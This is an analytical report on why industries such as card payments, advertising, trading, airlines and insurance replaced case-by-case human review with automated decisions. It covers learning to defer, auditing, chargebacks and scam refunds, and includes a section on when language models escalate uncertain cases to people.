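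*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for assigning fraud cases to analysts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly. A third program then assigns the whole batch to minimize the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine analysts, the system cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent.

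The analysts in these tests were simulated, because no large public dataset records several people's decisions on the same cases. Real analysts get tired, learn and consult each other, so 8.4 percent is a rough guide at best. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, also warn against training a model to ignore the cases it expects to hand over, because when staff are away the system has to decide the cases it handles worst.

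### Learning whether refusals were right

All of these methods require data on which past cases were bad, but a firm that refuses a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a fraud model at Stripe that performed much worse when the company retrained it a year later with the same method and the same amount of data. The first model had been blocking suspicious purchases all year, so their outcomes were missing from the new training data. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large decline. Firms could fill the gap by labelling every refused purchase as fraud, but some of those labels would be wrong. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) calls such data "selective noisy labels".

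As a remedy, Manapat describes approving a small random sample of the purchases the system would otherwise block. In his invented example, a system scores a million purchases and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. It approves a random 5 percent of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each sampled purchase represents 20 of the 100,000, so about 80,000 were fraudulent and 20,000 were good. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and got through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent.

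By the same figures, the system would refuse about 20,000 of 910,000 good purchases, a false-decline rate of 2.2 percent. Public data on card payments do not include this rate.

Approving the 4,000 frauds in the sample would cost $800,000, at $200 each. Manapat suggests setting a fixed budget, such as $10,000 a month, and spending most of it near the threshold, where the model is least certain. A purchase that scores 51 might have a fairly high chance of approval, and one that scores 100 a chance of one in 1,000 or less. Analysts then weight each approved purchase by one divided by its chance of approval. A small budget gives only a rough estimate, though. If four in five purchases were fraudulent, $10,000 would pay for about 62 of them at $200 per fraud. An estimate from that sample that 20 percent of refusals were wrong would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

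Lenders face the same problem with the people they turn down. The German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those Kreditech had accepted normally. Kreditech usually accepted about 69 percent of applicants. If the unscored group had the same mix of applicants, those it would have refused defaulted a little over three times as often as those it would have accepted. The scores were therefore useful, but Kreditech needed the experiment to find out how useful.

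Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid is cheaper than lending to them to find out. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a method that infers these outcomes for some refused applicants, but found that it had only modest potential to improve credit scores. They found it more promising to correct the way lenders evaluate their models.

### Random audits of approvals

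Mistaken approvals can also go unnoticed, especially where no customer has a reason to complain. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no mistakes, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 audits with no mistakes, which would cost $15,000 at $5 each. The sample has to be random because auditing only suspicious cases reveals little about those the model wrongly classifies as safe.

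Random checks also make a threshold harder to exploit. If a shop reviews every order above $500 and none below, a thief can find the limit by trial and error and then place orders for $490. Auditing a random sample of the smaller orders can reveal this kind of fraud, but it can't stop a large automated attack. Stripe responded to one wave of automated card testing by retraining its models and limiting how many requests its system would accept in a short time. The limits alone blocked nearly 40 million card-testing transactions in a year.

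Audits can also detect drift, a gradual change in the cases that makes old scores misleading. If orders that score 2 percent come to have a 4 percent chance of fraud, a shop with a 2.5 percent threshold will keep allowing orders that it should review, and it couldn't detect the change from the scores alone.

### Reviewers who rarely find anything

If a cautious firm lowers its threshold so that people see more cases, the reviewers get worse at spotting the bad ones, because most of the extra cases are innocent and people miss more when there is rarely anything to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Bad cases were much rarer than 1 percent at Mellon Bank, where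 staff once reviewed thousands of accounts for each fraud they found.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The same was true of professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Some of the shift is reasonable, since a doubtful case is more likely to be innocent when bad cases are rare. It becomes harmful when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

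Most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed, including slowing them down. Planting known cases among the real ones has worked better. Airport systems insert images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards, and many countries require this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students searching for letters. In one experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, without a significant increase in false alarms.

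The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another of their experiments, people looked for both a T and an O. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, people got no better at finding the other. A fraud department that planted only stolen-card cases might therefore not help its analysts notice a hijacked account. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) add in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some planted airport images look unrealistic, which may make them less useful. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

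These are all visual searches, while a fraud analyst reads records, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Firms could still use planted cases to measure whether reviewers, such as Cigna's doctors, catch mistakes at all.

### Language models that ask for help

A firm that uses a language model to decide cases needs to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. It can ask the model to state its confidence, or read the probability it assigns to each possible answer. *LoMASA* (2026), a system that prepares sales quotes and passes uncertain ones to a person, uses the probabilities because stated confidence tends to be too high.

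*HARISSA* (2026) adds a small program that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. On a set of medical questions, handing the least certain 8.7 percent of answers to a person removed 32 percent of the wrong ones, nearly four times as many as handing over the same number at random. But about two-thirds of the wrong answers still went out without review.

Firms can partly correct a model's overconfidence. If a model is right only 80 percent of the time when it claims to be 95 percent sure, a firm can measure the gap on cases with known answers and adjust for it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for stated confidence, then chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate of the answers the model gives alone. Such a guarantee is reliable only while new cases resemble the ones used to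 set the threshold.

No such correction helps if a model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested models that grade students' work and pass hard cases to a larger model. Claude Haiku's confidence separated easy cases from hard ones well enough that the system matched the larger model's accuracy for little more than the cost of using Haiku alone. Gemini Lite's reported confidence was almost the same every time, so the system had no useful basis for choosing which cases to pass on. A model's accuracy is also no guide to whether its confidence is useful for choosing cases. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that can consult a slower one. Among the models without task-specific training, the confidence of the two most accurate was no better than chance for this purpose.

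A model may also have a good estimate and use it badly. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models to predict outcomes, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then to choose whether to act on the prediction or ask a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 25 percent, which is the lower limit c/L from the review formula.

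The models differed widely in when they chose to act rather than ask. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when its accuracy was about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point only at 91 percent. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the model and task conditions tested. Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and letting it reason for longer raised how often it chose correctly between acting and asking from 64.7 to 87.1 percent.

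Training worked even better. After learning to calculate the expected cost step by step, a small Qwen model chose correctly in almost every case, including on a task it had not trained on. However, the prompt gave the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, the model produced its own estimate and chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time, so it still needed an outside source for p in the review formula.

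Stronger models released since then may judge themselves better, but wording alone can change whether a model asks for help. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt into models' reasoning, then recorded whether they solved a problem alone or passed it to a software tool. Across 18 experiments, models used the tool more often after a sentence of doubt than after one of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem alone. A firm could avoid some of this by using the model only to estimate the chance of error. Ordinary software would then compare that estimate with a threshold set by people to decide whether to send the case to a person.

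## Reversing errors and deciding who pays

Correcting mistakes afterwards can replace checking decisions in advance only if someone notices the mistake, someone can undo it or compensate the victim, and someone with enough money has a duty to pay. Many correction systems lack at least one of these. Few patients appeal a denied insurance claim, so most wrong denials stand. An airline that oversells a flight can compensate a passenger who misses a wedding as a result, but it can't undo the loss. An insurer can't recover an overpayment from a fraudster who has disappeared.

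Credit cards come closest to having all three. Customers see the charge on a statement, the charge can be reversed, and a bank or a shop has to bear the loss.

### How a chargeback works

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy $200 headphones from an online shop, and the bank's system approves the purchase.

1. The cardholder notices the charge and complains to the bank. The payment processor Adyen gives the usual limit as 120 days, or up to 540 in some cases, such as travel booked long in advance. Separately, US law requires the bank to investigate if a credit-card customer complains in writing within 60 days of the statement.
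2. The customer doesn't have to pay the disputed $200 during the investigation, and the bank may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. With a debit card, the money has already left the account. Sonbuchner (2021), in *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, explains that the bank then has ten business days to settle the matter or must generally return the money provisionally. This gives it up to 45 days in total, or 90 for purchases at a point of sale.
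3. The bank sends the dispute to the acquirer, which takes the $200 from the shop's account. If the account is empty, the acquirer covers the loss, according to Visa's guide for merchants.
4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as proof that the buyer passed an identity check. Earlier orders from the same device and address can also help.
5. If the two sides still disagree, Visa decides. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputes, puts the fee for a ruling at $600, so few shops would go that far over a pair of headphones.

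Visa (2017) allowed up to 100 days for a dispute: 30 for the shop's response, 30 for a further challenge, 30 for the reply to that challenge and 10 for arbitration. But CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a rule from the US consumer-finance regulator, gives the bank two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days, to settle a credit-card complaint. After that, the bank can't take back a refund even if it finds evidence that the charge was correct. So the bank may have to refund the customer before it knows whether the shop will pay.

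Correcting an error is often as automated as the original approval. ChargebackStop, another company that sells dispute services, says Visa's system assigns the loss in fraud disputes by fixed rules, with no manual review of the evidence. Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, about one for every 3,100 transactions on its cards.

### Making the party that can prevent fraud pay for it

Under US law, a credit-card customer owes at most $50 for a thief's use of the card, or less if the thief took less than that before the customer told the bank. If the thief used only the card number, by telephone or online, the customer owes nothing, according to CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. These limits apply even if the customer misses the 60-day deadline for a billing complaint. A bank has to investigate before it can make the customer pay, so refunding a small amount may be cheaper.

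The card networks' rules then divide the remaining loss between the bank and the shop. Under Visa's rules, which vary somewhat by region, the usual result is:

| Type of fraud | What the shop did | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit copy of a chip card | Read the chip and sent its full data | Bank |
| Counterfeit copy of a chip card | Used a terminal that can't read chips | Shop |
| Stolen card number used online | Ran Visa's identity check, and the buyer passed | Bank |
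| Stolen card number used online | Tried the check, but the bank doesn't take part | Bank |
| Stolen card number used online | Didn't try the check | Shop |

Suppose counterfeit cards cause $1,000 of losses a year at one shop, and a chip terminal costs $300. If the banks bear the losses, the shop would be spending $300 to save the banks $1,000. Once the shop bears them, the terminal is a good investment. The online rule also gives both sides an incentive, since a shop escapes the loss by attempting the check and a bank has a reason to make the check reliable.

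When a shop skips the check, the bank approves the order but the shop pays if the approval was wrong, so the bank has less reason to refuse a doubtful purchase. This may help explain why online shops still screen about a fifth of their orders by hand, while banks review almost no purchases before approving them.

Making refunds easy also makes false claims easy. Merchants call it friendly fraud when a customer disputes a genuine purchase and keeps the goods. In Visa's 2026 survey, 64 percent of merchants said such disputes had increased. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) puts friendly fraud at 43.8 percent of all chargebacks, based on answers from about 250 merchants. That figure includes honest mistakes, such as failing to recognize a shop's name on a statement, and comes from a company that sells help with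 the problem.

Estimates of the cost are even less reliable. Financial IT's *£3.5Bn Claimed by Friendly Fraudsters Over 12 Months* (2026) reports an estimate by the payments company emerchantpay that British customers received £3.5 billion in a year from false disputes. The company estimates that 7.9 million people made one and that 6.5 million of them got £441 each. But 6.5 million refunds of £441 come to £2.9 billion, so the £3.5 billion seems to include people whose banks turned them down. Even £2.9 billion is more than twice the £1.3 billion that British banks reported for all payment fraud in 2025, so it is hard to believe without better evidence.

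### When exchanges cancel trades

A share trade is harder to reverse than a card payment because the person on the other side may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a faulty program buys 100 shares from a trader at $13 each, and the trader then buys 100 back from someone else at $10. The trader has made $300. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the trader loses that profit and has 100 unwanted shares. To put everyone back where they started, the exchange would have to cancel the second trade too, and then any trades that the second seller went on to make.

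Exchanges therefore cancel a trade only if the price was so far from normal that the other side had little reason to rely on it. In 2012, Nasdaq's rule for "clearly erroneous" trades covered prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", according to Treasury & Risk (2012). After the 2010 flash crash, the exchanges had added fixed percentage thresholds so that traders could work out in advance which trades would stand. When an error affected more than 20 stocks, a trade could be cancelled only if its price was at least 30 percent away from a reference price.

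This rule determined which trades were cancelled after Knight Capital's router sent millions of mistaken orders in August 2012. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades at least 30 percent above or below the opening price, according to Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. Only six of the roughly 150 affected stocks had trades cancelled. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. Mondo Visione gives the cut-off for Wizzard as $4.68, and trades at or above that price were cancelled. Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9 percent within minutes and Harley-Davidson fell 12 percent, but these moves were too small for any trades to be cancelled.

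Knight had to keep the rest of its trades. Its losses appear to have come from reselling overpriced shares for less than it had paid, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Other investors could rely on their trades because Knight paid for its own mistake, but Knight survived only because a group of financial firms put in $400 million. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty (CMS's *SEC* (2012)). A rule that let exchanges cancel more trades would have moved Knight's loss to people who had traded with it in good faith, and would have given other firms less reason to test their software.

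Price bands now prevent many of the trades that exchanges would once have cancelled. In 2022 American exchanges narrowed their cancellation rules for this reason.

### Bumped passengers and fake clicks

Airlines can't give a bumped passenger the missed flight, so they pay compensation. In the United States and the European Union, an airline that has sold too many tickets must first ask for volunteers, who give up their seats for an agreed payment. If too few volunteer, the airline chooses who stays behind and owes them a fixed amount.

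On US domestic flights, bumped passengers who arrive one to two hours late receive twice their one-way fare, up to $1,075. After two hours, they receive four times the fare, up to $2,150. The American rule therefore gives more to passengers with more expensive tickets, up to those limits. The EU's 2004 regulation bases the amount on distance. Passengers receive €250 for flights of up to 1,500 kilometres, €400 for most medium-length flights and €600 for the longest, with reductions if the replacement flight arrives soon enough. A passenger with a €40 ticket for a short flight can get more than six times the fare. EU lawmakers have been negotiating changes to the regulation.

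The airline chooses how many tickets to sell, so it makes sense for the airline to pay. But the payment has to be large enough to change that choice. In the earlier example of a 100-seat plane with 10 percent no-shows, selling 110 tickets rather than 105, at $160 each, brings in another $800 and bumps an average of 0.77 more passengers per flight. Compensating those passengers at four times the fare, or $640 each, costs the airline an average of $492, so it still makes money on the extra tickets. It would lose money on them only if each bumped passenger cost more than about $1,040, including the replacement seat.

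Advertisers have more trouble getting compensation because they often can't tell that anything went wrong. A cardholder can recognize a strange charge, but an advertiser who has bought a million impressions can't recognize which visitors were bots. The companies that sell the advertising usually have to find the fake traffic. When Google detects invalid clicks after charging for them, it can credit the advertiser and deduct the money from the publisher's earnings.

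Reversing an error is harder in an open advertising auction, where the payment passes through several companies. In 2017 Google refunded some advertisers for fake traffic they had bought through its bidding software, but at first it returned only its own fee, typically 7 to 10 percent of the price. The rest of the price had gone to exchanges and websites, and Google had no direct way to take it back.

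### Bank transfers that cannot be recalled

In Britain's Faster Payments system, money usually arrives within seconds, and a thief can move it on almost as quickly. The most difficult cases are authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money. The bank's identity checks don't help, because the person making the payment is the customer.

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. A bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly careless, unless they were vulnerable. The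 rule doesn't cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

This is compensation rather than reversal. Victims' banks recovered only 16 percent of the money in eligible claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. It found these changes:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
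|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses to international scams, which the rule leaves out | £21 million a year | £60 million a year |

Losses from domestic scams fell by 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The refunded share looks low because the total includes losses the rule doesn't cover. For eligible claims, the share was 88 percent, or £316 million, in the first 18 months (PSR, 2026).

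The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Part of Frontier Economics' evidence is that the banks with the most fraud improved most. At the five that had received the most scam money relative to their size, the rate fell by 52 to 94 percent, while at the five that had received the least, it fell by no more than 23 percent. Some of this fall might have happened anyway, since unusually high figures tend to move back towards the average. But receiving banks had previously paid almost nothing towards refunds, and several firms said in interviews that the new cost had led them to act, with one calling it "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

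Banks began checking incoming payments more closely, which helps them find accounts that criminals use to collect money. Many also improved their warnings to customers, and some began holding risky payments while specialist staff spoke to the customer. Making banks pay for scams brought back some human review before payment in a system built for instant transfers.

Critics have a point about the cost. Silvija Krupena of the payments consultancy RedCompass Labs called the scheme "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system" in Payment Expert (2026), several months before the evaluation came out. The fall in losses counts against her claim that the scheme doesn't prevent scams. But it costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on top of the refunds, and some criminals have probably moved to payments it doesn't cover. If the rule caused the whole rise in international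 scams, and also prevented £18 million of scams that victims have yet to report, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is better, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

Refunds don't seem to have made customers careless so far. Banks rejected only about 3 percent of claims for lack of caution, though some told the evaluators that they found this ground hard to use. In January 2025 only 24 percent of consumers knew the refund scheme existed, so it could hardly have changed most people's behaviour. Customers may act differently once more of them know about it.

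### Whether reversibility came first

Firms may have been able to automate these decisions because customers already had a way to undo mistakes. Credit cards fit this explanation well. Congress passed the $50 limit in 1970, according to the legal archive OpenJurist, more than twenty years before banks began to use neural networks to detect card fraud. The rules on chip terminals and online checks came later, in response to fraud.

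US airlines also fit this pattern. Regulators required them to compensate bumped passengers from the 1960s and to ask for volunteers from 1978, four years before American Airlines began using its automated system for discount seats. However, regulators acted because airlines were already overbooking. Europe introduced its first rule only in 1991.

In the other cases, most protections came after something had gone wrong. Google had an early refund policy for invalid clicks, but widened it in 2006 to settle a lawsuit by advertisers, in a deal worth up to $90 million. Stock exchanges could already cancel mistaken trades before the 2010 flash crash, but that day they had to choose the cut-off for cancellation after the trades had happened. They set fixed percentages only later that year. Faster Payments opened in 2008, but its users had no general right to a refund after a scam until 2024.

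Firms could evidently automate before they had a good way to reverse errors if somebody else bore the losses, as scam victims did for years.

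## Which conditions explain the loss of human review

High volume is the only one of the four usual explanations for the loss of human review that holds in all five industries. The other three have exceptions: insurers had weeks to decide, a trading firm lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, and advertisers still have trouble telling which ads increase sales. The figures below come from particular firms and markets and are not industry averages.

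| | Card payments | Online advertising | Airline seats | High-frequency trading | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | A few seconds at most | 80–1,000 milliseconds (Google) | Hours or more, since airlines set limits in advance | Microseconds in a race | About a month (US health claims) |
| Volume | 901 million a day (Visa) | 2.7 trillion bid requests a day (PubMatic) | 2.2 million flights on sale (one large airline) | A trillion messages on the busiest days (New York Stock Exchange) | Over a billion a year (traditional Medicare) |
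| Usual stake | One purchase | A fraction of a cent | A few hundred dollars | About £2 per race | $135 (a Cigna nerve test) to $729 (a Lemonade coat) |
| Feedback delay | Days or weeks for fraud; often never for refusals | Almost none for clicks; long or endless for extra sales | Until departure; never for what another limit would have earned | Often a second or less | About 18 months or more for Medicare's audits; never for most denials |
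| Who bears an error | Bank or shop for fraud; customer, bank and shop for a false decline | Advertiser | Airline and bumped passengers | Trading firm, sometimes other investors | Insurer or employer for payments; patient for denials |
| How it is reversed | Chargeback | Credit for detected fake traffic | Compensation only | Exchange cancels trades at extreme prices | Deduction from later payments; appeal |
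| What people still do | Set thresholds, investigate alerts | Set budgets and goals, choose sellers | Set fares, adjust forecasts and limits | Choose strategies and limits, stop faulty systems | Decide held claims and appeals, audit payments |

### Where each explanation runs into trouble

Deadlines of a few seconds can't explain why claims processing and airline bookings lost human review. They better explain the loss in the other three industries, but card networks and exchanges set those deadlines themselves, and British banks now hold some risky transfers in a system built to deliver money within seconds. If firms relax deadlines when they have enough reason to check, deadlines can't fully explain the loss of human review.

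High volume seems to move people from reviewing individual decisions to working on the decision rule. At airlines, for example, analysts still adjust the forecasts. How many people remain in that work probably depends on how often the rule needs correcting. The effect of high volume is also hard to separate from that of small stakes, because a business that makes a billion decisions a year usually has little at stake in each one.

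In trading, each mistake was small, but nothing reliably stopped a run of mistakes until firms and exchanges built limits, many of them after the flash crash of 2010. Firms can evidently automate without a limit on their losses, but it is less certain that they can carry on without one. Knight Capital needed $400 million from other firms to survive 45 minutes of bad orders. Limited losses may therefore do more to explain why automation lasts than why it begins.

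Advertising does not fit the fast-feedback explanation neatly, because firms quickly learn about clicks but not about extra sales. Better evidence about sales would improve the bids, but the lack of it has not led firms to bring back human review.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, tried to automate purchases where the stakes were far larger and feedback was slow. Its Zillow Offers business bought houses from their owners, repaired them and resold them. When Zillow decided to close the business in November 2021, it planned to sell 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021), or about $400,000 each. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (quoted in Fortune, 2021). If Zillow paid too much for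 a house, it could not reverse the purchase.

Zillow reduced human review of its offers even though neither a deadline nor volume forced it to. Its target was 5,000 homes a month, and at an hour each, about 30 full-time employees could have checked every offer. At first, an algorithm and Zillow's pricing analysts both contributed to the price, and a team of property experts vetted the offers. BloombergQuint's *Zillow home flipping experiment doomed by tech algorithms* reports that executives cut back the analysts' and experts' work to make offers faster, reduce expenses and buy more houses.

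In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's value, as its initial offer in some markets. Investors who later sued the company say this removed the pricing expert from that step, according to *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an early ruling by the federal court in Seattle.

But people still changed the pricing rule. By spring, Zillow's models had underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low to win as many houses as it wanted. The investors allege that purchasing managers then raised the algorithm's prices by up to 7 percent, under a programme called Project Ketchup (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, W.D. Wash. 2024). The court has not yet tested that account, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date.

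Airline analysts also raise their software's forecasts, but they do it to correct a fault that had been stable for years. If the investors are right, Zillow's managers were correcting for a rise in prices that could stop before the houses sold. On a $400,000 house, 7 percent is $28,000. Zillow (2021) told investors that it had wanted to be a market maker rather than a risk taker, and to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even, or $8,000 on the same house. A high-frequency market maker can sell what it buys within seconds, but Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. Michigan Public (2021) puts the programme's loss for that quarter at about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 per home bought.

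Keeping its reviewers would probably not have saved Zillow's home-buying business. The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021) points out that rivals such as RedfinNow had people check automated prices and the assumptions behind them, but Redfin closed its home-buying business too, a year after Zillow. A reviewer might notice that a house backs onto a motorway, but could not have predicted prices six months ahead much better than the model. Barton was probably right to blame the unpredictability of prices.

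Sale prices were also a less independent check on Zillow's estimates than they seemed. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, found that sale prices respond to the Zestimate, which Zillow then updates using those sales. If a high estimate leads a buyer to pay more, the sale makes the estimate look more accurate than it was.

### Anti-money-laundering alerts

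Banks also use software to look for signs of money laundering, such as repeated cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. The software sends alerts to staff, who close most of them as false alarms and investigate the rest. In the United States, a bank that finds suspicious activity must report it to the Treasury's financial-crime unit, generally within 30 days. People still do this work even though American firms file millions of these reports a year.

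Payments have usually gone through by the time an analyst reviews an alert. The analyst does review the decision to report a customer before it takes effect. The software alone decides which transactions raise no alert, and nobody looks at most of those. This is management by exception, though the number of alerts is very large.

US law requires a bank to report activity that it knows or has reason to suspect is criminal, to explain in writing why the activity looks suspicious, and to put a named officer in charge of compliance, but it does not explicitly require a person to read every alert. Government examiners can ask how the bank handled its alerts. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties after leaving most of its transaction volume unmonitored for years. A bank can treat a missed card fraud as a small, known expense, but the cost of failing to look for money laundering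 has no comparable limit.

A bank faces little legal risk if it reports an innocent customer, because the customer generally can't sue over a report. On cost alone, a bank might do best to report every alert automatically. The need for a written explanation has discouraged this, but less so now that language models can draft one.

Missing feedback also matters, because banks seldom hear whether a report helped to catch anyone. They can count how often analysts turned an alert into a report, but a model trained on those decisions learns to predict what analysts will report rather than who is laundering money. Analysts can't learn much from their own decisions either, so the missing feedback doesn't give them an advantage over software. But without feedback the bank can't show that the software is good enough, and a written record of an analyst's reasons is easier to defend to an examiner than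 an error rate nobody can measure.

Advertisers similarly lack feedback, but they automated anyway. The most obvious difference is that no examiner asks an advertiser to justify its bids. But a legal duty can keep a person in the process without ensuring that they review each decision, as when Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches.

### What theories of judgment predict

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied mistakes in judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They agreed that people develop real skill only where they can observe valid cues, which are reliably linked to what happens next, and where they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether those conditions hold.

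Kahneman and Klein concluded that algorithms do much better than people in two very different situations. The first is when cues predict the outcome only weakly, because an algorithm can find those cues and apply them consistently. The second is when cues predict the outcome almost perfectly, because people sometimes fail to pay attention. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Algorithms did better in 63 of the studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

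The theory fits several of the industries well. Card fraud and ad clicks involve rare events and weak cues, much like the loan defaults that Kahneman and Klein use as an example. Checks for duplicate claims are at the other extreme, where cues are strong. Trading can also fit, even though Kahneman and Klein consider the future value of individual stocks almost unpredictable. A program that cancels a quote after futures jump doesn't need to predict the share's value next year, because it uses a reliable link between futures and share prices that lasts for a fraction of a second.

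Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs:

- confidence that it uses the right variables
- a reliable, measurable outcome
- a body of similar cases
- enough benefit to justify the cost
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete

Zillow did not meet the last of these conditions. Neither did airline forecasts when COVID-19 arrived, which was when analysts could contribute most. Money-laundering alerts and many judgments of medical necessity lack a measurable outcome, so on this theory people should have kept making both kinds of decision, or at least both should have been harder to automate. But Cigna effectively automated medical-necessity denials, so the theory is better at predicting where algorithms will work than where firms will use them.

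The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and timely, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. His best-known example is a New York doctor of the early 20th century who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The doctor's predictions always came true because he carried the disease from one patient to the next on his hands.

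*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases a person learns from with the cases the person must later judge. In one example, a manager hires only applicants with high test scores and so never sees how the others would have performed. Likewise, a bank doesn't see what would have happened with the purchases it refused. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, the test looks better than it is, much as an ad gets credit for a sale that would have happened anyway. In another version, the applicants change without the manager noticing. More data may not fix any of these problems, because the mismatch is systematic rather than random.

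Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, makes the related point that choosing one action can prevent people from learning what the alternative would have brought. This applies both to human reviewers and to models trained on their decisions. Hogarth's account therefore predicts that errors will persist unnoticed in wicked environments, where feedback is missing or misleading, whoever decides. False declines and unappealed claim denials fit that prediction, but it does little to explain why a firm would replace human reviewers with a model that also learns poorly.

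Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris's 2005 article in MIT Sloan Management Review focused more on which decisions firms could practically automate. In a CIO column that draws on their research, Davenport adds that, besides being fast and frequent, the decisions should be highly structured, with well-understood factors and data already available online. Decisions in card payments, advertising and trading meet all of these conditions. Airline bookings and routine claims meet most of them but don't need an instant answer. Money-laundering alerts are frequent but poorly understood, and Zillow understood a house's current value better than its likely sale price in six months.

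This theory fits the cases best, partly because it was developed from some of them. The summary by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong shows that the 2005 categories already included airline pricing, routine insurance claims and fraud detection. Auctions for single ad impressions are a fairer test because they spread later, and the theory fits them too.

Davenport also warns, in a passage quoted in *"no touch" service* (Andrews, 2005), that firms with fewer junior employees may struggle to find people with the experience to maintain later systems. If skill comes from practice with feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argue, someone who has never decided individual cases may be badly prepared to set the rules for deciding them.

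### Limits of the comparison

Automation lasted in all five industries, so comparing them leaves out the firms that tried it and gave up. Hogarth and colleagues call this survivorship bias, and give the example of failed entrepreneurs, whose disappearance makes success look more likely than it is. Even if five other industries with high volume and small stakes had returned to human review, these five would look the same. Zillow and money laundering supply some of the missing evidence, but two cases picked for their contrast are not a random sample of failures.

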